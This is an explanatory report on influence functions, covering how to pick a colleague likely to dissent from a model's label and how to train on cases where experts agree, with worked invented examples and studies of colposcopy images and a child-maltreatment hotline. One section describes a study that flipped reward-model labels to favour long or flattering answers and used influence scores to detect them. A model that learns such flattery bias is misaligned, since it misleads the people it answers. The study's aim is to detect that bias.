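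A doctor who certainly differs from her colleagues can still be likely to agree with the model. Suppose three doctors have judged equal numbers of similar patients, and one has an influence of −0.1. By the shortcut formula, her own referral rate is 0.3 below the pooled rate. If the pooled rate is 0.6, she refers 30% of such patients and will probably contradict a "refer" label. If it is 0.93, she refers 63% and will probably confirm the label. The minimum should therefore increase with the distance between *f*(*x*) and the threshold *τ*. Outside this simple model, the conversion from influence to an expert's own rate is not exact, so a hospital would have to find suitable minimums by testing them on past cases.

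### Penalties and the Hessian

Developers often add a regularisation penalty to the loss to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data too closely. A common one, the *L*₂ penalty, is *λ*/2 times the sum of the squared parameters, where *λ* (lambda) sets its strength. At the minimum, the gradient of the loss plus the penalty is zero, so the experts' gradients add up to −*λθ̂* instead of zero. The influences add up to *λ* ∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *θ̂*, where *H* now includes the penalty. Giving every expert more weight increases the weight of the data relative to the penalty, which can change the prediction.

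All the experts can then have influence in the same direction. Suppose the penalty is equivalent to adding twenty imaginary photographs to the data, ten with a referral and ten without. The pooled estimate for the doctors with rates of 95%, 93% and 92% falls from 0.933 to 0.906, so all three now refer more often than the model predicts. Their influences are +0.014, +0.007 and +0.004, and the version of the rule that can return nobody returns nobody. With the same penalty, C's influence in the earlier example is still clearly negative, at −0.072.

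Whether this works depends on the strength of the penalty. With eight imaginary photographs instead of twenty, the estimate is 0.922, just above the third doctor's rate, and the rule selects her again. Developers usually choose the penalty that gives the most accurate predictions, but that penalty may not separate real dissenters from doctors who are slightly below average, so a minimum size is still necessary.

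The calculation also requires an invertible Hessian. If two features carry almost the same information, many combinations of parameters fit the data about equally well, and small chance variations in the data can greatly change the calculated influences. De-Arteaga and colleagues used principal component analysis to replace overlapping features with a smaller set of uncorrelated ones. An *L*₂ penalty helps directly by adding *λ* to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues used an *L*₁ penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the parameters. This penalty has no curvature, so it helps only by setting some parameters to exactly zero, which drops redundant features.

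Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, meets these conditions if the features do not overlap too much. Decision trees do not, because their loss has no gradient with respect to their parameters. Neural networks have gradients, but developers rarely train them all the way to a minimum, and their Hessians often have no usable inverse. Koh and Liang tested influence on a small image-recognition network that had not reached a minimum, adding a correction to make its Hessian invertible. They used influence to predict the effect of removing a training image, then measured the effect by removing the image and continuing the training. The predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.86.

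More recent evidence on neural networks is mixed. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and tested whether three approximate influence methods could identify those sentences. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. *Under the Influence* also cites earlier findings that the usual adjustments to the Hessian change what influence measures, and that influence can miss the effects of whole groups. A hospital would therefore have good reason to calculate doctors' influence with a simple model, even if a network would predict their judgements a little better.

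To save computing time, Koh and Liang calculate the product *H*⁻¹∇*f*(*x*) once for each new case instead of inverting the whole Hessian. Combining that product with each training case's gradient takes little computation, so finding every doctor's influence takes little more work than finding one doctor's.

### Experts with different numbers of cases

In the shortcut formula, an expert's influence depends on how many cases she judged as well as on how much she differs from the rest. When the numbers are unequal, the rule can select somebody who judged a great many cases and differs only a little. In this invented example, three doctors judged 200 similar patients and the pooled rate is 0.625, so the label is "refer":

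| Doctor | Patients judged | Referral rate | Influence | Influence per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 80% | +0.088 | +0.0009 |
| Second | 90 | 50% | −0.056 | −0.0006 |
| Third | 10 | 0% | −0.031 | −0.0031 |

The second doctor, who is as likely to confirm the label as to contradict it, has the lowest influence. The third doctor has never referred such a patient. The last column shows normalised influence, which is each doctor's influence divided by the number of training cases that doctor judged. By this measure, the physician would ask the third doctor. Her referral rate is based on only ten cases, but its 95% confidence interval runs only from 0 to about 28%, so she is still the better choice for a physician who wants a dissenting opinion.

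De-Arteaga and colleagues' formula for recommending second opinions is not normalised, but the formula in De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, which they cite for the estimation method, is. This difference should have had little effect on the second-opinion experiment, because each of the six physicians had judged every case. It could often change which doctor gets the request for a second opinion in a hospital where one doctor has read thousands of photographs and another a few dozen.

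The number of cases an expert judges matters more when their judgements all affect the model in the same direction. Koh and colleagues calculated labellers' influence on a model's overall performance in two datasets. In the first, the labellers were simple automatic rules for deciding whether a text said that a chemical causes a disease. Rules that labelled more texts had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. Each rule gave only positive or only negative labels, so every text it labelled added to the same effect. In the second dataset, people had written sentences that agreed with, contradicted or were neutral towards a given sentence. The number of examples a person contributed did not predict their influence. This may be partly because people whose examples improved the model on one kind of text made it worse on others.

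A drawback of normalising is that it gives the most extreme scores to doctors who have judged very few cases. A fourth doctor who had seen one such patient and not referred her would tie with the third doctor, who declined to refer ten in a row. The shuffling test distinguishes the two, because chance could easily produce one non-referral but not ten in a row. Normalising never changes the sign of an influence, so a minimum size is still necessary.

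### What sharing parameters adds

When the pooled model just estimates a rate for each kind of case, normalised influence ranks the experts by their own rates. Independent models that estimate the same rates therefore recommend the same doctor. Without normalisation, influence is sure to give the same ranking only if every expert has judged the same number of cases of that kind. With this kind of pooled model, influence has no advantage over independent models when data are scarce, because each doctor's score still depends entirely on the few similar patients she has judged.

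De-Arteaga and colleagues say that the influence method does not need a large amount of data per expert. Any such advantage has to come from parameters that the model shares between different kinds of case. For a logistic regression without a penalty, the influence formula becomes

- *I*ᵢ(*x*) = *f*(*x*)(1 − *f*(*x*)) × Σⱼ (*y*ⱼ − *f*(*x*ⱼ)) × *x*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*ⱼ

where the sum (Σ) runs over the cases that expert *h*ᵢ judged. Each case contributes the difference between her judgement and the model's prediction, multiplied by a measure of how relevant that case is to the new one. A doctor who keeps declining to refer patients whom the model expects her to refer builds up a negative influence, and patients who differ somewhat from the new one can count towards it.

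Relevance in this sense differs from resemblance. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and examined which training images had helped it recognise a particular 7. When they left the Hessian out of the calculation, every 7 in the training data appeared to help, but including it showed that many of them had made the model less likely to recognise that image.

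Sharing can reveal a dissenter whom independent models would miss, but it can also identify the wrong person. In another invented example, a hospital has data on 300 patients, 100 each with mild, moderate and severe signs of disease. Its doctors referred 20% of the mild cases, 50% of the moderate cases and 80% of the severe cases. A senior doctor judged only 20 patients, all severe cases, and referred 10 of them. Two colleagues split the other patients in each group equally. Each referred 35 of 40 severe cases and matched the overall rates for mild and moderate cases. The pooled model is a logistic regression whose only feature is severity, scored −1, 0 or 1.

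| New patient | Pooled prediction | Senior doctor's influence | Each colleague's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.2 | +0.013 | −0.007 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | −0.026 | +0.013 |
| Severe | 0.8 | −0.047 | +0.023 |

With *τ* at 0.5, the label for a moderate case is "refer", and the rule selects the senior doctor. Although she has never judged a moderate case, this is reasonable because she refers severe cases much less often than her colleagues do. Her independent model could not use severity, because every patient she has seen had the same score.

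For a mild case the label is "don't refer", so the physician wants somebody who might favour a referral. The rule selects the senior doctor again, although she seems the least inclined of the three to refer anybody. This happens because the model has to fit a single straight line, on a log-odds scale, through all three levels of severity. Giving her judgements more weight lowers the line at the severe end and raises it at the mild end. Normalising doesn't help, because her influence is still the only positive one. A model with a separate parameter for each level of severity would avoid the mistake, but then her severe cases would not influence the prediction for a moderate patient either.

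## How well the influence method finds an expert who disagrees

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the influence method on images from colposcopy, an examination of the cervix with a magnifying instrument. Six physicians had each judged the quality of the same 98 images, and they disagreed about 66% of them. Because every physician had rated every image, the researchers could let each method choose a physician and look up whether that physician's rating contradicted the model's label.

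They used principal component analysis to reduce the number of features and trained logistic regressions with three-fold cross-validation. This means dividing the data into three parts, training on two of them, testing on the third, and repeating until each part has served as the test. A pooled model therefore learned from about 392 ratings at a time, and each independent model from about 65. The researchers scored only the images on which the physicians had disagreed:

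| Model's label | Approximate number of images | Influence method found a dissenter | Independent models found a dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 49 | 73% | 69% |
| No | 16 | 69% | 50% |
| Either | 65 | 72% | 64% |

(The numbers of images are calculated from the percentages.) The influence method also spread its requests more evenly among the six physicians, which would matter to a hospital that doesn't want to overload any one of them.

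### How much the result shows

The gap between the methods is about five images, 47 against 42, and three of the five come from the small group labelled "no". De-Arteaga and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the images are independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 60–82% for the influence method and 52–75% for independent models.

Both methods were tested on the same images, so the fairest comparison uses only the images where one succeeded and the other failed. In the best case for the influence method, it succeeded on every image where the independent models did, plus five more. If the two methods were equally good, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that the same method succeeded on all five. If instead the influence method alone succeeded on 15 images and the independent models alone on 10, two equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large more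 than 40% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the influence method is better.

Both methods probably did better than picking a physician at random. If the model's label matched the view of at least half of the six physicians, at most three could disagree with it, so a random choice would succeed at most half the time. A harder standard would be a fixed rule that ignores the image and always asks the physician who says "no" most often when the label is "yes", and the one who says "yes" most often when the label is "no". The independent models relied more heavily on a few physicians, as they would if their predictions mostly reflected how often each physician says "yes" overall.

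The influence formula suggests why the method might cope better with so few ratings. In logistic regression, the Hessian depends on the features and the predicted probabilities but not on the physicians' answers. All six rated the same images, so each accounts for exactly one sixth of it. Now suppose that somebody wanted a separate model for physician *h*ᵢ and started from the pooled parameters. A Newton step, which uses the gradient and the Hessian to estimate where the minimum lies, would move them by

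- −(*H*/6)⁻¹ *g*ᵢ = −6 *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

This is six times the movement in the influence formula, and multiplying every score by six doesn't change the ranking. So if the models had no penalty, the influence method ranked the physicians as if each had her own model that had moved only one step from the pooled one. An independent model is fitted fully to one physician, and with 65 ratings it fits more of the chance variation than a one-step model does.

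On this reading, the influence method worked as a simple form of partial pooling. The natural comparison is then with one of the partially pooled models that Xu and Jurgens found most successful at predicting individuals, but De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the influence method with entirely separate models.

The study left out the unanimous images, so it tested whom to ask but not whether to ask. A physician doesn't know in advance which images her colleagues agree on. If she had used the influence method on all 98, about 47 of the answers would have contradicted the label, plus any for images where the model disagreed with all six physicians, and about half would have confirmed it.

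The data also contain no correct answer apart from the physicians' own ratings, and nobody used the opinions to make a decision, so the experiment tests only the premise that past data reveal how experts differ. Image quality may be an easy test of that premise, because physicians may have lasting personal standards for an acceptable image, while their differences over a diagnosis may depend more on the patient.

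### Related experiments since 2022

Nobody appears to have repeated the test or extended it to other data. Later experiments on second opinions have chosen the second person in simpler ways. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), workers judged whether reviews were positive or negative without seeing the AI's prediction, and the researchers calculated how often each worker agreed with the AI across 20 reviews. They then grouped workers by level of agreement and drew each second opinion at random from a group. This method finds people who often disagree with the AI, but it doesn't predict who will disagree about a particular review.

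Other research suggests that the people most likely to dissent are the hardest to predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examined models that predict individual annotators' answers in several datasets. For annotators whose tendency to disagree with the others was one standard deviation above average, the normalised squared error of the predictions was about 0.025 higher (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033). If answers are scored from 0 to 100, the squared error rises by over 200. The pattern held across the families of algorithms tested.

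Part of the reason may be that careless annotators both disagree with others and answer unpredictably. A hospital would have no use for their disagreement. But a model that has learned mostly from conventional answers could also miss the colleague the physician wants to find, one whose view is unusual but consistent.

### Why disagreement is harder to infer than agreement

In their companion paper, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues used influence to identify cases on which experts would agree, and deliberately drew no conclusions about disagreement. They explain that inferring disagreement depends on the model having the right functional form, which is the kind of relationship it can represent between the features and the judgements. For example, logistic regression on a single measurement can represent referrals that become steadily more likely as the measurement rises, but not a pattern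 in which doctors refer patients when the measurement is either very low or very high.

A prediction of agreement does not depend on the model's form, because when a calibrated model gives a decision a 95% probability, experts make that decision in about 95% of cases. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues turn this into a confidence interval. With 400 such cases, its lower end would be about 93%. A poorly chosen model will identify fewer cases of agreement, but its predictions of agreement will still be sound.

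Poor predictions don't show that experts differ, because the experts may all follow a rule that the model cannot represent. In this invented example, Dr D and Dr E follow the same rule. Both refer 90% of patients with a low or high measurement and 10% of those with a normal one, but they have seen different patients:

| Measurement | Patients seen by Dr D | Patients seen by Dr E | Both doctors refer | Pooled prediction | Dr D's influence | Dr E's influence |
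|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 20 | 90% | 0.63 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Normal | 50 | 50 | 10% | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20 | 80 | 90% | 0.63 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The pooled model is a logistic regression whose only feature is the measurement, scored −1, 0 or 1. It cannot fit referrals at both low and high measurements, so it predicts the overall rate of 0.63 for every patient. For a new patient with a high measurement, the label is "refer" and the selection rule chooses Dr D, who is 90% likely to confirm it. She looks like a dissenter because most of the patients she referred had low measurements, so giving her cases more weight tilts the model's line down towards the high end.

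Shuffling the doctors' names among the cases tests whether an influence is due to chance, so it would not expose this mistake. Dr D's influence is about four standard deviations from zero, and more data of the same kind would make it look even more certain. Independent logistic regressions would also choose Dr D. Letting the regression also use the square of the measurement corrects the mistake, and both doctors' influences fall to zero.

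A model can also hide real differences between experts. Suppose two doctors refer patients at the same overall rate, but one refers mainly older patients and the other mainly younger ones, and the model has no information about age. If both doctors see similar patients, neither has any influence, even though they would disagree about most patients.

The colposcopy test was protected against mistakes like the one about Dr D because the six physicians rated the same images. Any misfit in the model affected them all equally, and two physicians who gave identical answers would have had identical influence. A hospital where each doctor sees her own patients lacks this protection. Before relying on influence, it could have several doctors judge the same past cases and check whether the predicted dissenters actually dissent.

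### What the calculation requires of the model

The calculation doesn't work for decision trees, but De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues point out that the model used to study the experts can be different from the one that gives the recommendations. A hospital with a tree-based tool could fit a logistic regression to the same past judgements and use it only to choose a colleague.

The two models may then disagree. If the tool's label is "refer" but the logistic regression gives a probability of 0.3, even a doctor with no influence would probably contradict the tool. The hospital would need to compare each doctor's likely answer with the label the decision-maker sees.

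Computing time is a minor problem for small models. With *n* training cases and *p* parameters, building and inverting the Hessian takes a number of operations proportional to *np*² + *p*³. For 10,000 cases and 100 parameters, that is about a hundred million operations, which an ordinary computer can do in under a second. A language model with eight billion parameters would have a Hessian with more than 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers who study such models have to approximate it.

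### Giving an expert more weight and removing her

Each colposcopy physician supplied a sixth of the ratings, a large group of training cases. Influence is exact as the extra weight on such a group approaches zero, but its estimate of the effect of removing the whole group is an extrapolation. Koh and colleagues tested this extrapolation and found that influence mostly understated the effects of removal but ranked the groups well.

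The formula understates the effect of removing a group because it uses the Hessian of all the data. The remaining cases constrain the parameters less, so the parameters move further than the formula predicts. When a model only estimates a referral rate, the true effect of removing a doctor is the predicted effect divided by one minus her share of the cases. Doctor C had judged a third of the patients, so dividing the predicted rise of 0.133 by two thirds gives the exact rise of 0.2.

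Koh and colleagues found that a single Newton step, which recalculates the Hessian without the removed group, predicted the effects of removal much more accurately than the influence method. For the six colposcopy physicians, who rated the same images, this correction would multiply every influence by 1.2 and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking is less reliable when people have contributed different material. For individual crowdworkers who had written sentences for a language dataset, Koh and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 between predicted and actual effects, depending on the genre of text. They also constructed artificial data in which the influence and the Newton estimate point in opposite directions.

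Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, showed when the extrapolation goes wrong by removing up to 5% of the training cases from logistic regressions on images, text and sound. Influence greatly underestimated the effect of removing them when there were about as many features as cases, as in a set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish with 2,048 features each. It was accurate when cases greatly outnumbered features or the penalty was strong. Their correction divides each case's influence by 1 − *h*, where *h* measures how much that case contributes to the Hessian. It adds almost no computing time and brought the estimates close to the true effects.

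In a later paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the error grows. They analysed logistic regression with *n* cases and *d* normally distributed features, and considered removing *k* cases at random. Apart from logarithmic factors, the average gap between the influence estimate of the parameters and the Newton estimate is proportional to

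- (*k*^(3/2) *d*^(1/2) + *k*^(1/2) *d*^(3/2)) / *n*²

Cutting the number of features by three quarters makes the last term eight times smaller, which is another reason to condense the features as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. The proof assumes that *k* and *d* are much smaller than the square root of *n*. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar behaviour for larger random groups, but one doctor's patients are rarely a random group.

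A more accurate estimate of the effect of removing an expert is not necessarily a better guide to who will disagree. In the earlier example of doctors who had judged 100, 90 and 10 similar patients, influence without normalisation favoured the doctor with 90 patients (−0.056) over the doctor with 10 (−0.031), who had never referred any of them. Calculating the exact effects of removal makes this mistake worse, with scores of −0.102 and −0.033 respectively.

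Another recent refinement would also make little difference here. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, observe that adding up the influences of individual cases ignores how the cases interact. Two near-duplicates, for example, may each look important, but the sum of their influences misstates the effect of removing both. They add a term for each pair of cases, and their estimates ranked the effects of removing groups substantially better across six combinations of dataset and model. But the added term depends on how sharply the quantity of interest curves as the parameters change. In logistic regression, the log-odds of a referral is a linear function of the parameters, so the term is zero on that scale.

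*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a group's influence can be near zero either because every member has little effect or because large effects cancel. This cancellation is more relevant to choosing a doctor. The paper measures the hidden variation among members as half the variance of their individual scores. In tests on a logistic regression and two neural networks, influence estimates tended to be less accurate for groups with more hidden variation.

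The effects of a doctor's judgements on the prediction often cancel out when the judgements are yes or no. Suppose the pooled referral rate for a kind of patient is 0.6, and a doctor has referred six out of ten. Her six referrals push the prediction up, her four other decisions push it down, and her influence is exactly zero. She would still contradict a "refer" label 40% of the time. A doctor whose influence is near zero is therefore typical of her colleagues, but she may not agree with the model.

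### Tracing people's feedback in language models

The use of influence functions is more developed in research on human feedback for language models. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's scores then guide the language model's training. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* reports experiments with 15,000 comparisons and a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters.

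The researchers deliberately biased two versions of the data, reversing 6.56% of the labels in one to favour longer answers and 4.17% in the other to favour flattering or overly agreeable answers. They calculated a score for how much each comparison harmed the reward model's predictions on a separate set of trustworthy labels. A reversed label scored higher than an intact one 80% of the time for length and 71.1% for flattery, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods. The method also found more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same rate of false alarms.

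The method was also tried on the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores to be mislabelled, against 13 of 100 chosen at random. They considered 38 of the flagged labels correct and called the other 15 ties. The scores are useful for deciding which labels to review, but a label that conflicts with the trusted set is often correct.

Another experiment simulated an expert and a non-expert who gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and length. The non-expert labelled 8,218 pairs of answers and the expert 432. An algorithm adjusted the non-expert's weights according to which non-expert labels helped or harmed predictions of the expert's choices. This raised the non-expert's agreement with the expert by 15.8%, while two methods based on the distance between examples lowered it. Both labellers were simulated and scored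 each quality of an answer identically, so they could differ only in the weight they gave it.

These experiments support the idea that influence can recover differences in how people judge. They also relied on a set of answers known to be trustworthy, which the physician lacks. As few as 50 were enough to detect bias, but the set had to resemble the training data. When the trusted labels came from a different dataset, the success rate for length bias fell from 80% to 62%. De-Arteaga and colleagues' method compares each doctor with the pooled model instead, so it can show that a doctor differs from her colleagues but not who is nearer the truth.

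### Accuracy in large networks

Influence estimates for large neural networks measure something slightly different from those for logistic regression. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that in a network they approximate how the trained model responds when one example gains weight, and do not directly predict the result of retraining without it. The underlying calculation, which Choi and colleagues describe, adds weight to the chosen examples while penalising changes in the network's outputs and parameters. The difference matters less for choosing a dissenter, because De-Arteaga and colleagues' method also measures the effect of a small increase in weight.

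A more serious difficulty is that the scores depend on technical choices. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) reports that, in language models, influence calculated from the middle attention layers was often more reliable than influence from the first layers, which earlier researchers had recommended. Averaging the scores across layers, the usual practice, also did worse than other ways of combining them. A hospital using a network could get a different expert's name depending on the layers it chose.

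Sindlinger and colleagues show that accuracy can vary widely even within one model. For each test item, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the relevant pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% did. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did in their largest model, while a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts that link two names, such as a country and its capital, at most 35% did. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences for such facts mentioned only one of the two names.

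Similarly, a network might connect a new medical photograph with a doctor's past ones because the same camera took them, and her influence would then have little to do with how she judges disease. If the model were instead a logistic regression on a few well-understood features, a hospital could check which features made those past photographs relevant.

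## Cases on which all experts agree

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues used influence to find cases on which all experts would agree, before anyone used it to find an expert who would disagree. A second opinion on such cases would probably repeat the first. A developer might also want to train a model on the experts' decisions in these cases, if the outcomes the organisation recorded are a poor guide to what matters. Skipping the second opinion and training on the experts' decisions both depend on the experts being right when they agree.

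### Agreeing with oneself and agreeing with others

An expert agrees with herself if she makes the same judgement each time she sees the same kind of case. Expert consistency means that different experts make the same judgement on the same kind of case. If three of five doctors always refer a certain kind of patient and the other two never do, each doctor agrees with herself, but the five are not consistent.

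Researchers usually measure consistency by having several people judge the same cases. In *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision making*, 49 child-welfare professionals read ten descriptions of families and rated the quality of care. The reliability of their ratings was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 24.7% of the variation came from some professionals being systematically harsher or more lenient than others. Experts who differ this much overall may still agree about some kinds of case, which are the only kinds De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues need.

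Most organisations have only one judgement per case, so they have to infer whether experts would agree. They can start with the confident predictions of a calibrated model trained on all the experts' decisions, but the decisions behind a confident prediction might all have come from one person. Suppose a child-abuse hotline has a single worker at night, who takes nearly all the calls of a certain kind and always sends an investigator. The model will confidently predict an investigation for those calls, based almost entirely on that worker's decisions.

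De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues therefore also look at each expert's influence on the model's prediction. If the model is confident and no single expert can change its prediction much, its confidence probably doesn't depend on any one of them.

### Three measures of influence

They summarise the experts' influences on a case with three measures. The first two can be written in several equivalent ways, and these are convenient for working by hand:

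- **Centre of mass** measures how widely the influence is spread. Rank the experts from the largest influence to the smallest, ignoring plus and minus signs, and average the ranks, weighting each by the size of that expert's influence. The result is 1 if one expert has all the influence. If 20 experts have equal influence, it is 10.5.
- **Aligned influence** measures whether the experts push the prediction in the same direction. Add up the positive influences and the negative ones separately, and divide the larger total by the two combined, again ignoring signs. The result is 1 if everybody pushes the same way and 0.5 if the two sides balance.
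- **Negligible influence** is a check that every expert's influence is below some small limit.

A case joins the set of consistent cases, *A*, if it meets two conditions. First, the model must be confident, meaning that *f*(*x*) is below *δ* or above 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is a small number such as 0.05. Second, either the centre of mass and the aligned influence must both be high enough, or every expert's influence must be negligible. The developer chooses all the cut-offs.

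An invented example shows what the first two measures add to confidence. A hospital has data on 400 similar patients. The pooled model estimates the referral rate with a penalty that has the same effect as adding eight imaginary patients, four of them referred.

| Who judged the patients | Pooled prediction | Influences | Centre of mass | Aligned influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doctors, 100 patients each; all refer 98% | 0.97 | +0.002 each | 2.5 | 1 |
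| Doctor A alone; she refers 98% | 0.97 | A +0.009, others 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four doctors, 100 patients each; three refer 100%, Doctor D refers 88% | 0.96 | +0.010 for three, D −0.020 | 2.2 | 0.59 |

The predictions are almost the same, but the four doctors agree only in the first row. In the second row, the low centre of mass indicates that Doctor A has all the influence. In the third, the low aligned influence indicates that Doctor D influences the prediction in the opposite direction from the others.

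The first test works here because the penalty allows all four doctors in the first row to shift the prediction in the same direction. Without the penalty, the influences would add up to zero, and for doctors with equal caseloads the aligned influence could not exceed 0.5. The check for negligible influence covers the case where all the doctors have identical rates, which would make every influence zero and leave the first two measures undefined.

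For that check, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues use normalised influence, which is 0.0023 ÷ 100 for each doctor in the first row and 0.0092 ÷ 400 for Doctor A in the second. These values are equal, so any limit that accepts the four doctors who agree will also accept the one who judged every patient by herself. A model that shares parameters between kinds of patient may do better, because other doctors' decisions about somewhat different patients can counteract hers. A hospital could also count how many doctors have judged cases like the new one, and refuse to infer consistency from one or two.

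### Outcomes that leave something out

Developers often train a model on recorded outcomes instead of experts' decisions, because an outcome seems more objective. A hotline may want to know which children are in danger, but it records only which ones the authorities later removed from home. The recorded label captures only part of what the decision is about, a difference that De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues call a construct gap. A child in danger may stay at home because the family accepted help.

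Labels of this kind are still in use. Los Angeles County's child-welfare department launched a model in 2021 to help supervisors oversee high-risk investigations. According to LA DCFS's *Report Addendum No.1* (2026), the department trained the model on 292 features to predict whether a child would enter foster care within 24 months of an investigation.

A second problem is that the experts' decisions can determine which outcomes are recorded. When a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives this as an example of selective labels. Let *Y* be the outcome and *D* the decision, with *D* = 1 for the decision that allows the outcome to be seen. The developer wants P(*Y* = 1 | *x*), the chance of the outcome for any case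 with features *x*. Training on recorded outcomes gives P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *D* = 1), the chance among only those cases where the experts chose *D* = 1.

Statisticians often correct for missing data by giving more weight to the cases that were unlikely to be recorded. If judges release 2% of a certain kind of defendant, each one released counts as 50. The correction fails when judges release none of them. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so there might be no released defendants to reweight. A model can only extrapolate to such cases from other kinds of cases, and it may get them badly wrong even though every judge finds them easy.

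### Learning from experts where they agree

The 2018 paper proposed filling this gap with the experts' decisions. The method trains a model to predict the decision, which is on record for every case. It then takes the cases where the predicted chance of *D* = 1 is below a small number *ε*, here 0.05, and adds them to the training data as if the experts' expectation had come true. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova state that the method assumes experts are likely to be correct where they are consistent. They left the problem of misconceptions that experts share to later work.

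One test of the method used calls to the child-maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. Workers either "screen in" a call for investigation or screen it out. The data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with more than 800 variables for each. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within 730 days, which was known only for screened-in calls.

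On the real data, adding the cases made no difference to overall accuracy. Workers' decisions to screen out a call could rarely be predicted with high confidence, so there were few cases to add. The model trained on outcomes alone also already gave fairly low scores to the calls that workers would confidently screen out.

The researchers then altered the data so that the assumption held. They treated every call with a 90% or lower chance of being screened in as both screened out and harmless. The model trained only on recorded outcomes did not learn that these calls were harmless, because its training data included none of them. Adding the experts' consistent decisions corrected this. The usual test uses only cases with a recorded outcome, so the error appeared only when the test data also included the experts' decisions. On real data, a test that includes those decisions would be partly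 circular, because it counts the experts as right wherever they agree.

The later method makes two changes. It uses influence as well as confidence to decide where experts agree, and it learns from consistent decisions in both directions, so experts can also correct an outcome that is on record. The combined label for a case with decision *d* and outcome *y* is

- *d* if the case is in *A*
- *y* otherwise

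Suppose workers consistently screen in calls about a certain kind of neglect, but the authorities rarely remove the child. A model trained on removals would score these calls as low-risk, while one trained on the combined labels would score them as high-risk.

When experts consistently make a decision that the recorded outcome contradicts, the outcome may have missed something the experts saw, or the experts may all be wrong. The combined label matches the experts' decision in both cases, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

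### Twenty simulated triage experts

In a simulation, researchers know the right answer and can make the experts wrong on purpose. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues created 20 artificial experts to triage patients, which means sorting them by how urgently they need care. They measured each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who needs urgent care above one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

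A model trained on outcomes alone reached an AUC of 0.80. With combined labels, the AUC rose to about 0.86. The experts' agreement supplied information that was missing from the outcomes.

The researchers also gave every expert the same deterministic bias against women, so that it affected every woman's assessment in the same way. The AUC of the combined labels fell to 0.60, far below the AUC for outcomes alone, because the method detected the experts' agreement, as designed, and replaced the outcomes with their shared mistake.

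A rough calculation shows how a single rule can do so much damage. Suppose that half the patients are women, that men and women need urgent care equally often, and that a model has learned to rank every woman below every man. AUC compares an urgent patient with a non-urgent one, and there are four equally common kinds of pair:

| Urgent patient | Non-urgent patient | Chance of ranking them correctly |
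|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | 0.86 |
| Woman | Woman | 0.5 |
| Man | Woman | 1 |
| Woman | Man | 0 |

The 0.86 is based on the assumption that the model still ranks men as well as before, and the 0.5 on the assumption that it has learned nothing about which women are urgent. The average is 0.59, close to the simulated result. The overall figure also doesn't show how uneven the harm is, because the model would still work well for a hospital that treated only men.

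A weaker bias would do less harm to this method. If each expert overlooked an urgent case in a woman 70% of the time, the pooled model would give such cases a 0.3 probability of being judged urgent. That is too uncertain for the set *A*, so these women would keep their recorded outcomes. The same would happen if ten of the experts were always biased and ten never were. The method is most vulnerable to errors that every expert makes every time, which a professional guideline or a standard part of medical training could produce.

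### The child-maltreatment hotline

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues also returned to the Allegheny County hotline, studying 46,544 referrals with removal from the home again as the outcome. Each call went to only one worker, so there was no direct way to compare workers' judgements.

The workers consider more than the chance of removal when they decide whether a family needs a visit. The researchers found high-risk cases in which the workers had accounted for danger that the removal label did not fully capture. A model trained only on removals would tend to rank these children too low, and a worker who followed it would be using a narrower definition of harm than her own.

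The researchers compared the models by precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive. Combined labels significantly improved precision for the high-risk cases that the removal label had missed. Taking the simulations and the hotline study together, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues report that models trained on combined labels predicted better than those trained on outcomes or experts' decisions alone.

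They warn against treating the hotline results as a reason to deploy such a model. Precision measures how well a model picks out certain cases in old records. It doesn't show whether workers would make better decisions with the model's help, or whether an investigation would do a family more good than harm. Unlike the simulation, the hotline data also have no known correct answers. If the workers shared a mistaken belief about some kind of family, a model that learned from their agreement would repeat it. The triage result suggests that the damage could outweigh the gain.

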